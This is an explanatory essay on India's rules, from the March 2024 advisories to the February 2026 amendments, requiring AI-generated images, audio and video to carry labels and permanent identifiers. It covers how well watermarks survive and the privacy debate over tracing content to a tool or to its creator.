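# Should India require AI-generated content to carry permanent identifiers traceable to its creator or tool?

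## What India has required, from the 2024 advisories to the 2026 rules

India requires online services to label realistic AI-generated images, audio and video as synthetic and, where the technology allows, to put a permanent code in each file that traces it to its source. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which regulates the internet for the central government, first asked for such a code in a March 2024 advisory and made it compulsory on 20 February 2026. In 2024 the ministry wanted the code to identify the person who made a deepfake (a realistic fabrication of someone's face, voice or actions), but the current rules require it to identify the software used. Digital rights groups, industry bodies and lawyers still dispute whether such marks can last, how much they harm privacy, and whether the ministry had the power to require them.

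### Who the rules bind, and what a mark is

MeitY regulates online content mostly through intermediaries, which are services that store, carry or publish other people's content, such as social networks, messaging apps and web hosts. Section 79 of the Information Technology Act, 2000 protects an intermediary from liability for what its users post if it exercises "due diligence", a protection known as safe harbour. The IT Rules, which MeitY issued under the Act in 2021 and has amended several times, set out what due diligence requires. Platforms with more than five million registered users in India, which the rules call significant social media intermediaries, have extra duties. A service that ignores the rules risks losing its safe harbour and may then have to answer in court for its users' content.

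An image generator or a chatbot is less clearly an intermediary than a social network is, because it makes content as well as carrying it. In July 2026 the government told Parliament that whether an AI service is an intermediary depends on what the service does, the news agency ANI reported in *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). The identifier duty binds only intermediaries, so it would not cover a generator that falls outside that category.

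A service can mark synthetic content in several ways. A visible label is a notice that people see or hear. Provenance metadata is attached to the file and records which tool made or changed it. It describes the file's history, not whether the content is true, a distinction the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security draws in *Public content provenance for organizations*. A watermark is a signal hidden in the pixels or sound that software can read but people don't notice. A permanent identifier is a unique code, carried in metadata or a watermark, that is meant to stay with the content and point to its source. Engineers disagree about how close any mark comes to being permanent.

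### Four texts in two years

MeitY's advisory of 1 March 2024 covered any intermediary whose software could produce synthetic text, audio or video that might serve as misinformation or a deepfake. The intermediary was to label such output or embed in it a permanent unique identifier that could reveal the user of the software, the creator of the content or its "first originator". MeitY took the last term from its 2021 rules on messaging services, where it means the person who first sent a message. The ministry had designed the idea for tracing a viral forward to its author.

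The uproar that followed was mostly about the advisory's permission clause, not the identifier. In that clause, MeitY told intermediaries to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models to users in India. A week earlier, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister for electronics and IT, had publicly accused Google of breaching the IT Rules over its Gemini chatbot's answer about Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Start-up founders saw the permission clause as the beginning of a licensing regime. Aravind Srinivas, the head of the AI search company Perplexity, called it a bad move by India. Pratik Desai, whose company KissanAI builds AI assistants for farmers, said it had demotivated him after four years of full-time work in the field.

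Chandrasekhar replied on X on 4 March that only large platforms, not start-ups, would need permission. He also described permission, labelling and user consent as a kind of insurance for companies that consumers might otherwise sue. This calmed some critics, but the exemption for start-ups appeared only in the minister's posts, not in the advisory, and lawyers were already asking whether an advisory could bind anyone.

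On 15 March MeitY replaced the advisory. Companies no longer needed permission to release an under-tested model and only had to warn users that its output might be unreliable. MeitY also rewrote the identifier clause, which drew much less notice. The identifier now had to show that the content came from the intermediary's "computer resource", a statutory term that covers software as well as machines. The clause no longer mentioned the creator or the first originator. But MeitY added that if a user later changed the content, the metadata should make it possible to identify either that user or the computer resource that made the change.

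Nineteen months later, on 22 October 2025, MeitY proposed making the advice law by publishing draft amendments to the IT Rules. Under draft rule 3(3), as set out in a commentary on the legal site Mondaq, an intermediary offering tools for synthetic content would have had to ensure that the content was "prominently labelled or embedded with a permanent unique metadata or identifier". The mark had to take up at least 10% of the visual display, or the first 10% of an audio clip's duration. Read literally, the 10% requirement applied to the label, the metadata and the identifier alike, although metadata takes up no display space. The draft also dropped the sentence about users who make later changes, which had been the last reference to the creator in the identifier clause.

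MeitY published the final rules in the official gazette on 10 February 2026 as G.S.R. 120(E), and they took effect ten days later. JSA's *Amendments to the 2021 intermediary rules* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the draft with the final text, reports that the ministry dropped the 10% threshold, narrowed the definition of synthetic content and added exclusions for good-faith uses. JSA infers that lobbying had some effect. Nasscom, the main trade body of India's technology industry, had complained during the consultation that the draft was too broad and that its technical feasibility was doubtful.

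| Text | Content covered | Mark required | What the identifier must reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory, 1 March 2024 | Text, audio and visuals that could serve as misinformation or a deepfake | Label or permanent identifier | The user, creator or first originator |
| Advisory, 15 March 2024 | The same | Label or permanent identifier | The intermediary's computer resource; for later changes, the user or resource responsible |
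| Draft rules, 22 October 2025 | Any synthetic information that reasonably appears authentic | Label or permanent identifier, covering 10% of the image or the first 10% of the audio | The intermediary's computer resource |
| Final rules, 10 February 2026 | Realistic audio and visuals only | Prominent label, and permanent metadata with an identifier "to the extent technically feasible" | The intermediary's computer resource |

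The change from "or" to "and" in the third column matters more than the 10% figure that drew attention in 2025. MeitY's earlier texts used "or", so a service could put a notice on the picture and embed nothing. The final rules use "and", which makes the identifier a separate duty. The same sentence qualifies that duty with the words about technical feasibility, which apply to the metadata and the identifier but not to the visible label.

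### How the 2026 rules work

The requirements depend on whether the content is "synthetically generated information", or SGI. The official definition, which the government portal Vikaspedia reproduces, covers audio, visual or audio-visual content that someone has artificially or algorithmically created or altered using a computer resource. The content must also appear real and depict a person or event in a way that people are likely to find indistinguishable from a natural person or real-world event.

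Whether content counts as SGI does not depend on whether AI was used to make it. According to a commentary on the final rules, also published on Mondaq, the wording is technology-neutral, so a convincing composite that an editor assembles by hand in ordinary photo software can be SGI too. A cartoon is not SGI, however much AI went into it. A photorealistic picture of an empty beach also seems to fall outside the definition, because it shows neither a person nor an event. Nishith Desai Associates (2026), another law firm, expects obvious parody to fall outside it as well, but considers the status of satire, re-enactments and embellished footage unclear, because they may fool some viewers but not others.

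MeitY then excluded several things from the definition. Routine or good-faith editing is not SGI if it does not materially change the meaning of the original. Good-faith documents, training materials, research outputs and illustrative content are also excluded, unless the result is a false document. Tools used only to improve accessibility, clarity, translation or searchability are exempt if they do not change the substance of the content. Plain text is also outside the definition, although JSA notes that AI-written text that amounts to a forged record may still create problems for a service.

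MeitY gave examples of these exclusions in an FAQ, which an unofficial site reproduces as part of MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*. The definition excludes cropping a picture, correcting its brightness, blurring a face or number plate, and adding subtitles. It covers cloned voices and generated images of people at events that never happened. The ministry says the FAQ is not a legal document, so a court could interpret the definition differently.

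Once content counts as SGI, the rules divide it into prohibited and permitted material. Prohibited SGI includes:

- child sexual abuse material, intimate images that the subject did not consent to, and other obscene or privacy-invading content;
- false documents and false electronic records;
- material on preparing or obtaining explosives, arms or ammunition;
- false depictions of a person or a real-world event that are likely to deceive, such as an invented speech or footage of a riot that did not take place.

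An intermediary must use reasonable technical measures, which may include automated filters, to stop users from making or sharing any of this. It must also warn users of the consequences, which include losing their account and having their identity disclosed to a victim. The duty to label content and embed a permanent identifier applies only to permitted SGI. The rules therefore ban most of the deepfakes that prompted them, and the identifier can help against unlawful content only indirectly, for instance when a tool marks everything it produces and its filters miss something harmful.

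An intermediary must give permitted SGI an easily noticed label or, for audio, a spoken disclosure at the start. Where feasible, it must also embed permanent metadata or another provenance mechanism, with a unique identifier for the computer resource that made or modified the content. It may not offer a way to remove these marks. MeitY's examples of forbidden features are a "remove watermark" button and an option to export a file without its metadata. The prohibition applies to the service, so a user who strips the marks with another program does not breach this rule, though the maker of that program might if it counts as an intermediary.

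MeitY's draft targeted services that enable people to create SGI, but the final rules also cover services that enable people to publish or share it. Nishith Desai Associates thinks this could extend to messaging apps, online marketplaces and cloud storage. It is hard to see how the identifier duty would work for these services, because the code must identify the resource that created or modified the content, and a service that only forwards a file has done neither. Presumably such a service must leave existing marks intact, but the rules do not specify this.

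Rule 4(1A) places further duties on large social media platforms. Before an upload appears, the platform must ask the user to declare whether it is SGI, and MeitY suggests a prompt as simple as "AI-generated: Yes/No". The platform must then check the answer by technical means, taking account of the content's nature, format and source. If the declaration or the check shows that the content is synthetic, the platform must label it clearly. The identifier can help with the check, because when an uploader ticks "No", the platform can consult metadata from the tool that made the video, among other evidence.

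A platform that knowingly allows synthetically generated information to circulate in breach of the rules is deemed to have failed in its due diligence, which puts its safe harbour at risk. The rules do not define "knowingly". Nishith Desai Associates note that it is unclear whether a platform could lose its protection for honestly failing to detect a fake, and they expect cautious platforms to over-label. If they are right, viewers will see labels on so much harmless material that they stop paying attention to them.

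If a sari shop owner photographs her window display with a customer in front of it and warms the colours before posting the picture, that is routine editing. The photograph is not synthetically generated information (SGI), so nobody has to label it or embed anything in it. If she then uses an online service to clone her own voice and has the clone read an advertisement, the recording is SGI because the clone sounds like a real person. It is probably permitted, since it deceives nobody about what she wants to say. The service must open the recording with a spoken disclosure and, if it can, embed a code that identifies the service's own system but need not identify her. When she posts the advertisement on a large platform, she has to declare that it is synthetic, and the platform checks her declaration and adds its label.

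If a fraudster clones the same voice to ask her supplier for a payment, the result is a false depiction of a real person that is likely to deceive, and the service has a duty to prevent it. It is less clear whether a label could make an imitation permissible without its subject's consent. The prohibition depends on whether the depiction is likely to deceive, and a prominent enough disclosure might make that unlikely.

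### What MeitY has proposed since

The February rules are law, though some news reports in August 2026 described them as new proposals. The confusion seems to have arisen from a statement that Jitin Prasada, the junior minister for electronics and IT, made to the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament. In the account Prokerala carried as *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026), Prasada listed labelling and "traceable metadata" among the things that intermediaries already have to provide. MeitY had already notified the rules by 26 February, when it published *Corrigenda* (2026) in the gazette to correct their references to criminal statutes.

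In April 2026, MeitY proposed that the label on synthetic content stay visible throughout. The February rules require a label to be prominent and easy to notice, but MeitY did not set its size or how long it must stay on screen, so a service can argue that a notice over the first few seconds of a video is enough. Requiring a continuous label would settle that question and make the label harder to lose when someone cuts a short clip out of a long video. It would also put a permanent overlay on lawful work, which film-makers and advertisers have more reason to mind than people who post short jokes. The proposal concerns what viewers see, and the hidden identifier would still identify the tool, as it does now. MeitY does not appear to have notified the proposal as of early December 2026.

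Another pending change would affect advisories like those of March 2024. According to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026), an official said in August that MeitY might separately notify a rule requiring intermediaries to comply with its advisories, clarifications and codes of practice or risk legal action. Under such a rule, MeitY could try to change what an identifier must reveal by issuing another advisory, without amending the rules on SGI again.

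The government has also begun discussing a broader AI law. On 8 October 2026 Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister in charge of MeitY, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month and named deepfakes as a major focus, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). Two weeks later he said that the risks of AI now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026). Some months earlier, the government had considered a law across all sectors unnecessary at that stage. The consultation paper did not appear within the month. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reports that on 6 December the ministry attributed the delay to those developments.

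## Whether permanent marks can work: the government's case and the technical objections

MeitY's case for marking synthetic content has four premises: realistic fakes cause serious harm, people can't reliably spot them, marks would let viewers and platforms identify them, and marks would help investigators trace a harmful file to its source. Hardly anyone in this debate disputes the harm. The technical argument is mostly about whether marks last long enough and appear on enough files to do what the ministry expects.

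### The government's case

Pressure on MeitY grew in November 2023, when a video with the actress Rashmika Mandanna's face on another woman's body spread across Indian social media. By the time the ministry published its draft rules in October 2025, the courts were involved too. ThePrint's *Govt proposes tighter rules for AI-content, deepfakes* (2025) reports that the Delhi High Court ordered Google to remove advertisements showing a fake arrest of the spiritual leader Sadhguru, and that the actors Aishwarya Rai Bachchan and Abhishek Bachchan sued for 40 million rupees over alleged deepfakes on YouTube. MeitY's note on the draft cited intimate images made without consent, fabricated political news, election manipulation and financial fraud.

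In January 2026 the ministry also sent X a notice about sexualised images of women that users were making with its chatbot, Grok. The episode is good evidence of harm, but it only weakly supports requiring an identifier. Grok had posted many of the images on X under its own name, so people could tell which tool had made them without a hidden code.

AMCHAM India, which represents American companies in the country, put the number of deepfake files online at 500,000 in 2023 and more than 8 million in 2025. Such estimates are rough, because nobody can count fakes they fail to recognise, but the increase is hard to doubt.

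MeitY's note describes the fakes as "indistinguishable" from real content, and research offers some support for this. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) had three experienced researchers judge whether each of 500 social media posts was generated or manipulated, and then whether it met the EU's definition of a deepfake. On most of the posts, their agreement on the main labels was between 0.59 and 0.69, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Some of that disagreement was about the legal definition, but ordinary viewers scrolling on a phone will presumably do worse.

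Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister, argues for marking AI-generated content on the grounds that "It is important that users know what they are seeing." The hidden identifier is meant mainly for platforms and investigators. NDTV's *The Unerasable Mark* described it as a file's "digital DNA". An investigator would read the identifier, learn which tool made the file and ask the company behind the tool for its records. MeitY also tells platforms, in FAQs reproduced by Vikaspedia, to preserve logs when they suspend an account over unlawful synthetic content.

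### One video, from generator to screen recording

Suppose a travel agent in Kochi uses a commercial AI tool to make a 20-second clip of a couple on a houseboat. The couple look real, so the clip is SGI, and it is probably permitted. The tool adds a watermark and follows the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

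Under that standard, the tool writes a manifest, a list of statements about the clip's origin, its edits and any use of AI. It computes a hash (a short number that changes if someone alters the file), adds the hash to the manifest and signs the result with a secret key. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a certificate ties the key to a company, so anyone with the right software can check who signed.

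A valid signature does not show that the scene in a file took place. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the standard, finds only two security claims in the standard's specifications: software can detect tampering with the credentials, and it can detect changes to the file, except in a range of bits that the signer is allowed to leave out of the check.

In SynthID, Google's watermarking system, one neural network makes the tiny changes to the image and a second network reads the pattern back.

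When the agent posts the clip on a social network, the manifest usually disappears. Platforms convert uploads into smaller files, which have no manifest unless the platform's engineers have arranged to copy it across. In October 2025, Washington Post reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it carried C2PA credentials and posted it on eight platforms, all of which stripped the credentials (*We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps*, 2025). The watermark is more likely to survive. Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own AI-made test files from four platforms in September 2026 and found most of the provenance signals gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's verification tools read.

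A good watermark can survive ordinary compression. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of the field, lists SynthID's robustness for still images at above 99% under common edits. But the European Broadcasting Union, which tests such tools for newsrooms, warns that heavy compression or filters can defeat the SynthID detector (EBU, 2026). It also cites a Reuters test from July in which Meta's detector missed some of the company's own images after cropping.

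A customer then forwards the clip on WhatsApp. The app may compress it again, which would remove any remaining metadata and weaken the watermark a little more. Encryption is the bigger obstacle at this step, because it prevents WhatsApp from checking the clip for marks on its servers. According to ThePrint, officials said in October 2025 that messaging services would have to curb a fake's spread once someone alerted them to it.

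Finally, somebody records the clip from the screen. The recording is a new file, so it lacks the manifest. The watermark may survive because the software captures the displayed pixels directly, though often at a different size and quality. Photographing a screen degrades the image more, and the EBU found that SynthID's detector missed a Google-made image photographed this way.

A clip that reaches a victim or a police officer will therefore probably have a watermark or nothing. Engineers can combine the two marks. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) describes a watermark that carries little information but reconnects the file to a fuller record stored elsewhere. That seems the most practical way to build a "permanent" identifier, although a company would have to keep the records available for as long as the files circulate.

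A code that identifies individual users must be longer than one that identifies only the tool. For example, 10 bits are enough to number about 1,000 tools, and 30 bits are enough to number a billion users. The longer code is harder to keep readable because designers can alter a picture only so much before people notice, and they must spread that alteration over more bits. If each bit had an independent 99% chance of surviving an edit, all 10 would survive about 90% of the time and all 30 only about 74%.

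Designers can add extra bits to repair errors, but this makes the code even longer. A longer code is harder to embed but not impossible, since the survey lists an image watermark, StegaStamp, that holds about 100 bits and can survive printing and photographing. But MeitY made the engineering much easier when it stopped asking for marks that identify the creator and asked for ones that identify the tool instead.

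### How often platforms read the marks

A surviving mark helps viewers only if a platform reads it and shows a label. In autumn 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested five platforms with 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own tools.

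Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 items from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and published the results as *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*. In September, Rijsbosch and colleagues made 17 files with ten tools and checked 59 uploads after 24 hours. The platforms had labelled 36 (61%).

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 (Indicator) | Share labelled, September 2026 (Rijsbosch and colleagues) |
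|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% | 82% |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% |
| X | Not tested | 41% |
| YouTube | About half | 63% |

The trend looks encouraging, but the two tests used different tools and the second was small, so YouTube's 63% is only five videos out of eight. Progress has also been uneven. In March, YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* (2026), but in September YouTube missed the one OpenAI video in the test. Some labels are hard to find because Instagram and YouTube put them only in the post's description, one or two taps away.

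Results were worse for posts that other people had uploaded. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 public posts, mostly by searching for topics such as war, floods and Donald Trump, and examined 500 of them closely. Platforms had labelled only 33% of the posts that the researchers judged to be deepfakes. The deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. Many such files have probably already passed through other apps or come from tools that add no mark.

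Much of this failure is the platforms' choice, which helps the government's case. Andy Parsons, who works on C2PA at Adobe, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally. Brendan Quinn, who heads the standards body IPTC, said platforms could implement C2PA "tomorrow" if they made it a priority. Adoption was voluntary when the 2025 results were recorded, and a law can change a company's priorities. India's rules already bar services that handle SGI from enabling the removal of marks. If a court decided that this ban covers a platform's own processing of uploads, stripping metadata as the Post observed would be a breach.

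A harder problem for investigators is that no single tool reads every mark. Lead Stories' *Google Gemini SynthID detector confuses results within same chat* (2026) points out that although OpenAI now uses Google's SynthID, Gemini recognises only content from Google's tools, so anyone checking a ChatGPT image has to use OpenAI's detector. Meta has its own watermark and detector. In August 2026 Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for public detectors at 13 AI companies, some of which were newly required to provide one under California and EU law. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports that seven appeared to have none, and that only one of the others had a detector that caught all of its own company's images. An Indian police officer with an unexplained video would have to try the available detectors one by one, and negative results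 from all of them would not show whether the video was AI-generated.

Even a label that people see has mixed effects. Several of the studies that Rijsbosch and colleagues review found that labels help people recognise AI content. Others found that labels lower belief in true claims that come with AI images and raise belief in misleading AI content that is unlabelled. A label also does little to help someone whose face appears in a fake intimate video, because the humiliation does not depend on viewers believing the video is real.

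### Fakes without marks, and marks on real footage

Open-weight models are the largest gap. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with a good enough computer can run the models at home. A person who does so for private use is not an intermediary and decides whether the software marks anything. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) adds that tracing through company records fails here too, because no company has a record. Researchers have tried to build the watermark into the model so that all its output is marked, but the survey concludes that no watermark is secure against a dedicated attacker with full access to the system.

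Commercial tools have also left gaps. The Washington Post reported in October 2025 that the version of Sora for software developers added neither C2PA credentials nor a visible watermark. A mandate can close such gaps, at least for companies India can enforce it against, but it can't do much about software that people already have on their own machines. Professional fraudsters have the most reason to use that software, so identifiers will work best on content from people who aren't trying to hide its origin.

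An unmarked file could therefore be a genuine recording, a fake from an open-weight model or a fake that has lost its mark. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that a missing mark would be a reason for suspicion only if real content carried marks too. Some cameras sign their pictures, starting with a Leica in 2023, but most footage Indians share is unsigned, and MeitY's rules do not require signatures.

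The reverse error is marking real footage as AI-generated. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* calls resistance to this "robustness to forgery" and says it is unclear how much it matters. It could matter a great deal to someone who films a police beating and then sees a platform label the video as AI-generated. C2PA's signature gives some protection because a forger doesn't have the company's key, but a watermark on its own has no signature. Platforms that automatically label content based on a watermark would need a quick appeals process.

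### When there is no mark to read

Rule 4(1A) obliges large platforms to check what uploaders declare, and for unmarked files that means a detector that looks for statistical traces of AI generation. Small error rates become large numbers at this scale. To illustrate, take 10 million uploads, of which 1% are synthetic, and a detector that catches 95% of synthetic files and wrongly flags 2% of real ones:

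- Of the 100,000 synthetic files, it correctly flags 95,000 and misses 5,000.
- Of the 9.9 million real files, it wrongly flags 198,000.

Although the detector sounds accurate, about two in three of its flags are wrong. That share depends heavily on how common synthetic content is. If 10% of uploads were synthetic, the same detector would produce 950,000 correct flags and 180,000 false ones, so about 84% of its flags would be right. This objection therefore becomes somewhat weaker as AI content spreads, though 180,000 people would still have reason to complain that their videos were wrongly labelled.

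The calculation also shows why an identifier is worth having despite the problems above. Reading a code that a tool put into a file should produce far fewer false alarms than guessing from how the picture looks, and each additional tool that reliably marks its output leaves fewer files to guess about.

### What industry asked for, and what it got

AMCHAM India supports labelling and traceability in principle, and most of its complaints are about cost and feasibility. In its February 2026 paper on the final rules, it says that no current detector is accurate enough to act on without many false positives. It expects smaller services to bear disproportionate costs and asks for duties that vary with a service's size and risk. It also wants India's requirements to fit the C2PA standard, which is still developing, so that a company can build one system for India and the United States.

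The draft's 10% label also drew objections from outside industry. In *Comments on the Draft amendments*, a submission for the consumer group CUTS International, Banerjee (2025) argued that the label could burden start-ups, creators and small firms and spoil the content. He too wanted alignment with C2PA, and asked for a cost-benefit assessment within 12 months.

MeitY conceded much of this when it dropped the 10% label and made the identifier subject to technical feasibility. AMCHAM interprets the feasibility condition to mean that a platform that can't yet embed metadata without disrupting its existing systems is not in breach, provided it makes good-faith efforts. The rules do not say this, and a court or the ministry could be stricter. Under AMCHAM's reading, platforms that now strip metadata could continue to do so for some time.

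MeitY made few concessions on timing. Companies had seen the draft in October, but they had only ten days between the final text and the date it took effect. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, applied the marking duty from August 2026 and allowed four more months for systems already on the market. Ten days may be enough to add a caption to a video, but it is very little time to build a watermark into a generator and test whether the mark survives.

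A senior ministry official argued that the large platforms can already comply with the rules, which only require the detection they already carry out with their sophisticated tools, according to LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026). The audits only partly support this, because the platforms can detect and label some AI content but miss a large share even of files that carry standard marks.

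The official also said the ministry supports the aims of efforts like C2PA but does not want to endorse any one of them. This avoids tying Indian law to a standard that foreign companies largely control. But it also means two tools can both comply while using identifiers that neither can read in the other's files. California's law, WITNESS notes, requires provenance data to follow widely adopted industry specifications, which avoids this problem without naming a standard.

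The government is relying on detection as well as marks. By July 2026 it had approved 13 "responsible AI" projects for detecting deepfakes, including one that identifies cloned voices in real time, according to *India Tightens Deepfake Rules, Trains 11 Lakh in Cyber Safety* (2026).

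## Tracing content to a tool or to a person: privacy and anonymity

An identifier that remains in a file lets an investigator trace the file to the tool that made it. Identifying the person who used the tool depends on what records the tool's company keeps and who can make the company hand them over. The privacy dispute is mostly about those records, because the 2026 rules don't require the file to contain anyone's name.

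### From a file to a name

Tool tracing identifies the system that made or changed a piece of content, while creator tracing identifies the person who used that system. MeitY's rules now require only tool tracing, but an investigator can often get from the tool to the person in a few steps.

Suppose a man in Pune signs up for an image service with his phone number and generates a realistic picture of a collapsed flyover. The picture spreads around the city, and the police want to know where it came from.

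1. The police read the identifier and learn which service made the picture.
2. The service searches its logs and finds the account that requested it.
3. The account record contains a phone number, and perhaps payment details and internet addresses.
4. The phone company matches the number to a name, since Indians have to show identification to get a SIM card.

Searching the logs may be easy or nearly impossible, depending on what "unique identifier" means. The rules require a code that identifies the service's computer resource, but they don't specify whether every file from that resource may carry the same code. If all the files share one, the company has to compare the picture with stored copies or fingerprints of its past output, and it can't trace the picture if it kept neither. The company can simply look up the code if each file has its own. A service that makes 5 million pictures a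 day produces 150 million in a month, and a 28-bit number is enough to tell them apart. Both designs seem to comply with the rules, although giving each file its own code is much closer to tracing the creator.

The logs also have to exist. The IT Rules require intermediaries to keep content they have taken down, and the registration details of people who have closed their accounts, for at least 180 days. SFLC.in (2026), a digital rights legal group, considers this period excessive. Neither provision requires an AI company to store every prompt and output, though many companies keep some of them anyway for billing or to catch abuse.

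In March 2026 MeitY proposed stating that these periods apply in addition to retention duties under any other law. SFLC.in objects that this could weaken people's right to have their data erased. The Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF), another Indian digital rights group, warns of surveillance and leaks in a statement carried in NewsClick's *MeitY Draft Rules an SOS for Digital Rights* (2026). Longer retention would also give investigators more time to trace a user from a tool's code.

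### When a service can reveal who a user is

Government agencies could already get these records before the 2026 amendments. Under rule 3(1)(j) of the IT Rules, an intermediary must, within 72 hours of a written order, give an authorised agency the information it holds, including to verify someone's identity. The order must state its purpose, but the rule doesn't require a judge to approve it.

Under the 2026 amendments, a service offering tools for synthetic content must warn users that, if they break the rules, it may identify them and disclose their identity to a complainant who is the victim or is acting for the victim (SCC Online, 2026). The clause qualifies this with the words "in accordance with applicable law".

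Lawyers can read this in at least two ways. It may only warn users about disclosures that another law already requires. But the rules also require services to take "expeditious and appropriate action" once they learn of a violation, and a commentary on Mondaq says this may include disclosure to a victim. A company that takes the broader view might disclose a user's name to protect its safe harbour, without waiting for a court order.

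MeitY's FAQs support the narrower reading. According to the version that Vikaspedia reproduces, a service discloses a user's details to a complainant or a competent authority "where required under applicable law" and following due process. The answer isn't legally binding, though, and it doesn't describe that process, including who checks that the complainant is really a victim, whether the user learns of the request before the disclosure, and how the user can contest it.

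The same answer covers users who make unlawful content and those who "otherwise violate" the rules or a platform's terms. Nishith Desai Associates expects platforms' terms to require users to declare synthetic content truthfully. Someone who wrongly ticks "No" on a harmless video could then count as a violator. The condition that another law must require disclosure should protect that person, but only if companies follow it.

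Indian courts already order platforms to disclose subscriber details in suits over fakes. MeitY could remove most of the uncertainty by stating that a service may disclose a user's identity to a private complainant only under a court order.

### What the civil society groups want

IFF has objected most strongly. CADE's *IFF issues initial statement on India's draft information technology amendment rules, 2025* summarises its first statement on the October 2025 draft. IFF accepted the aim of curbing intimate deepfakes and election manipulation but described compulsory labels and identifiers as compelled speech. It also objected that the draft brought synthetic content under the existing traceability provisions, which raised concerns about encrypted messages. WITNESS quoted a statement in which IFF's founder, Apar Gupta, asked MeitY to withdraw the draft and write a new framework that respects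 rights.

IFF considered the final rules worse than the draft. In a statement reproduced in full in NewsClick's *New IT Rules Violate Digital Rights, Undermine Constitutional Protection for Users* (2026), it objects that the disclosure clause bypasses judicial oversight and exposes people to harassment, doxing (publishing someone's private details) and vigilante attacks. IFF describes the clause as mandatory and says nothing in it requires a court order or a criminal investigation. The clause does mention neither, but IFF leaves out the qualification about applicable law, so its reading is the most alarming one available.

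IFF's objection to the April 2026 proposal for continuous labels is mostly practical. According to CADE's *Indian digital rights group criticises latest proposed changes to IT Rules*, IFF argued that a platform loses control of a video once users download, edit and repost it, and that aggressive enforcement could get lawful speech removed. It also complained of "consultation fatigue" because MeitY changed the proposals while people were still commenting.

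SFLC.in is less opposed to the February rules. Its *SFLC Initial Comments on 2026 SGI Rules* (2026) welcomes the narrower definition, the separation of lawful from unlawful content and the condition of technical feasibility. It objects on privacy grounds that services may share a user's information with a complainant without any prescribed procedure. It fears that this could lead platforms to link accounts to identity documents and build a registry of users. The rules require neither, but a service that expects to have to identify users has a reason to collect better proof of identity. SFLC.in did ask MeitY to withdraw in full a later set of amendments, from March 2026.

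SFLC.in doesn't oppose all creator records. Its comments on the 2025 draft praised an Election Commission advisory that requires political parties to keep internal records of their AI-generated campaign material, including creator details and timestamps. This is a form of creator tracing, but it applies only to parties, not to ordinary voters who make memes, and the parties keep the records themselves instead of embedding them in the files.

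IT for Change (2025), a non-profit that works on technology and social justice, accepts labels, metadata and identifiers, and anonymity is not its main concern. It wants these measures in a separate AI law that also requires risk assessments and audits. It worries that under the IT Rules, AI companies could label harmful content that their own systems generated and then claim safe harbour for it. It also wants platforms to slow the spread of harmful fakes and to employ trained moderators, partly because people misuse reporting systems against dissenting and marginalised voices.

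WITNESS, which has worked on the C2PA standard, wants provenance data to record how a file was made without identifying who made it. WITNESS (2025) proposed rewording the draft rule so that metadata would describe the process and tools, and would identify the user only with their explicit and informed consent. It cites California's AI transparency law, which distinguishes data about the system from users' personal data and protects the personal data.

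MeitY did not adopt that wording. WITNESS's *India's Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026) argues that the final identifier doesn't give viewers the information they need. If a rights group uses AI to work on footage of an attack, viewers need a "recipe" showing what the software changed, which a code for the platform doesn't provide. WITNESS asks for revisions, including requirements that a judge authorise any disclosure and that the user receive advance notice.

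WITNESS also says there is no lawful way to correct or redact metadata that identifies someone, because the rules forbid its removal. That overstates the restriction, since users may still remove the metadata with their own software. But people who rely on an ordinary online editor may have no practical way to do so.

WITNESS's own solution also has a limit. A recipe without a name can still contain the time of each edit and an unusual combination of tools, which a company could match to its logs. Leaving personal data out of a file stops strangers from reading it there, but India would also need limits on logs and disclosure to stop a company or a government from tracing the creator. WITNESS's demand for a judge therefore matters at least as much as its demand about metadata.

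### Is it enough to identify only the tool?

MeitY's best reply to these groups is that the final text requires the identifier to reveal only the computer resource. That answers the fear that every file would carry its creator's name. A stalker who downloads a woman's AI-edited video can't read her identity from the identifier, and an official can't compile a list of creators by scanning a million videos.

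It doesn't answer WITNESS's point that a government can compel the company to connect the code to an account. MeitY's FAQs list "traceability" as one purpose of the marking rules, so such a demand would not be surprising. How much privacy people lose also depends on where the file appears. When someone posts a video on a social network, the platform already knows the account, so the identifier reveals little more. The identifier matters most for privacy when the file has been shared beyond the place it was first uploaded.

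A pseudonymous satirist might post a realistic video of a state minister praising potholes. If the joke is obvious, the video may not count as synthetic content under the rules. If some viewers could believe it, the minister might claim to be the victim of a prohibited false depiction and ask for the satirist's identity. The social network may have only a throwaway email address, but the identifier leads to the video generator, where the satirist may have paid with a card in their own name. A code that identifies only a tool can therefore expose a user who has protected their pseudonym everywhere else. The case for requiring a court order, as IFF and WITNESS demand, is strongest here, because somebody has to decide whether the video was unlawful before anyone reveals who made it.

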